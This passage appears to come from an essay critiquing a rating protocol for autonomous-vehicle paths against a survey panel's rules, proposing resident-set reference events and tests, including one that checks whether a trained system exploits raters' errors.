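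A collision also counts as a single safety fault. Under the fixed deductions alone, a path whose only fault is a collision would score 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. A car that hits someone has often also reacted late or broken the law, and raters could then use their discretion. But the protocol describes that discretion only for paths with several faults, and it doesn't specify how much to deduct.

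Averaging adds to the problem, because a system that falls from 10 to 4 in one scene can make up the loss by scoring one point higher in six other scenes of the same type. Coarse deductions are defensible for a benchmark, since they are easy to apply and usually put the three paths in a sensible order, but they don't provide amounts of harm that a developer could add up across people or trips.

### The panel's rules applied to the protocol

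| The panel's rule | What Waymo's protocol does |
|---|---|
| Sample at random | Selects rare scenes on purpose |
| Describe the case accurately | Shows views on all sides, maps and other road users' later movements, but not sound or the street's history |
| Remind people of alternatives | Gives raters several paths to compare |
| Offer a "no answer" option | Describes none |
| Ask for reasons | Records why raters chose the critical moment; the criteria partly explain the scores |
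| Check the response to the size of the harm | Fixes the deduction whatever the number of people |
| Prove that respondents understand | Trains the raters, but reports no test of their understanding or agreement |

Selecting rare scenes is right for a test of difficult driving, but it leaves out most of what residents complain about. For example, parking smoothly outside a bedroom at two in the morning is neither rare nor difficult. To measure the effect on a street, a developer would have to sample from everything its cars do there, including between rides.

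Raters who watch what happened next could easily overlook that the recording shows how people responded to the path the real car took. If the woman pulled her son back from that car, a closer path tested on the same recording looks safer than it would have been, because she is already out of the way. Knowing what happened next can also lead raters to mark down a considerate car. If the car brakes because a child might step into the road, and the child stays where he is, a rater who knows this may take off a point for overcautious braking.

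Raters should have a "can't tell" option, even though Johnston and colleagues found that surveys can often do without one. Raters who are unsure have no safe default like a survey respondent's "no" vote, which leaves things as they are.

The panel's rules about money don't apply to the driving-rating protocol. A rater's household budget isn't at stake, so reminding him of it would serve no purpose, and his vote on a tax would show what he would pay rather than what the affected person lost. For the same reason, there is no need to choose between asking what he would pay and asking what compensation he would accept.

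Conservative design applies to the driving protocol too, but in the opposite direction. In a lawsuit, a low estimate protects the company from paying for harm that may not exist. When raters underestimate the harm a car does, the woman suffers from the error. In unclear cases, the cautious choice for her is therefore the higher estimate of harm, though only within limits, because excessive caution burdens passengers. The benchmark's minimum of 4 works against her because it removes the lowest scores, which may be accurate, whereas the panel wanted to remove implausibly large values.

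The panel also suggested that both sides in a lawsuit approve the main features of a survey before it begins. An operator and the residents of a street could approve rating criteria in the same way. Residents would probably have asked for criteria on noise, fright and blocked ramps, which Waymo's five criteria cover only if a rater counts them as safety faults.

### Standard events for a street

Reference events modeled on the panel's standard spills could give raters the fixed points they lack. People who had lived with the events, rather than a jury of experts, would set the values, and zero would be the same minute with no car in it. In an invented example, residents put a car idling for a minute at −1, a close pass that makes a parent pull a child back at −9, and a collision that breaks someone's leg at −500. A contractor rating a new clip would say which two events it falls between and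 which it is closer to. If he puts it halfway between the idling car and the close pass, it scores −5.

Because these scores have a zero and equal gaps between them represent equal differences, a developer could add them up over a night or a street. The contractor's task would also be easier, because he would compare events instead of inventing a number. He could still miss a harm that the clip doesn't show, and the residents' values would not suit everyone. For example, people who use wheelchairs would need to set a separate value for a blocked ramp.

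### Tests for a rating scheme

The developer should have to show that a rating scheme meant to speak for bystanders passes these tests:

1. Raters notice who is affected. The developer mixes clips of events that residents found harmful with ordinary clips from the same streets, and raters have to pick out the harmful ones and identify the people affected.
2. The total harm rises with the number of people. Separate groups of raters see the same event with one, three or ten people affected, and their scores rise about as fast as the sum of those people's own scores.
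3. Repetition counts. Forty stops a night come out worse than one, by about as much as residents report, even after the developer has averaged the scores.
4. Serious harm stays visible. No minimum score or average lets a system that injures someone rank above one that mildly annoys a few people.
5. Raters predict what the people affected would say. On a random sample of events, their scores come closer to residents' scores than the residents' own average does, and they are not consistently too high or too low. The developer checks this separately for groups such as wheelchair users.
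6. Scores stay much the same when a clip comes back weeks later or the question uses different words.
7. The scheme still works after training. Once a system has trained on the scores, residents score a new sample of its behaviour. If the raters' scores have gone up and the residents' have not, the system has learned to exploit the raters' mistakes.
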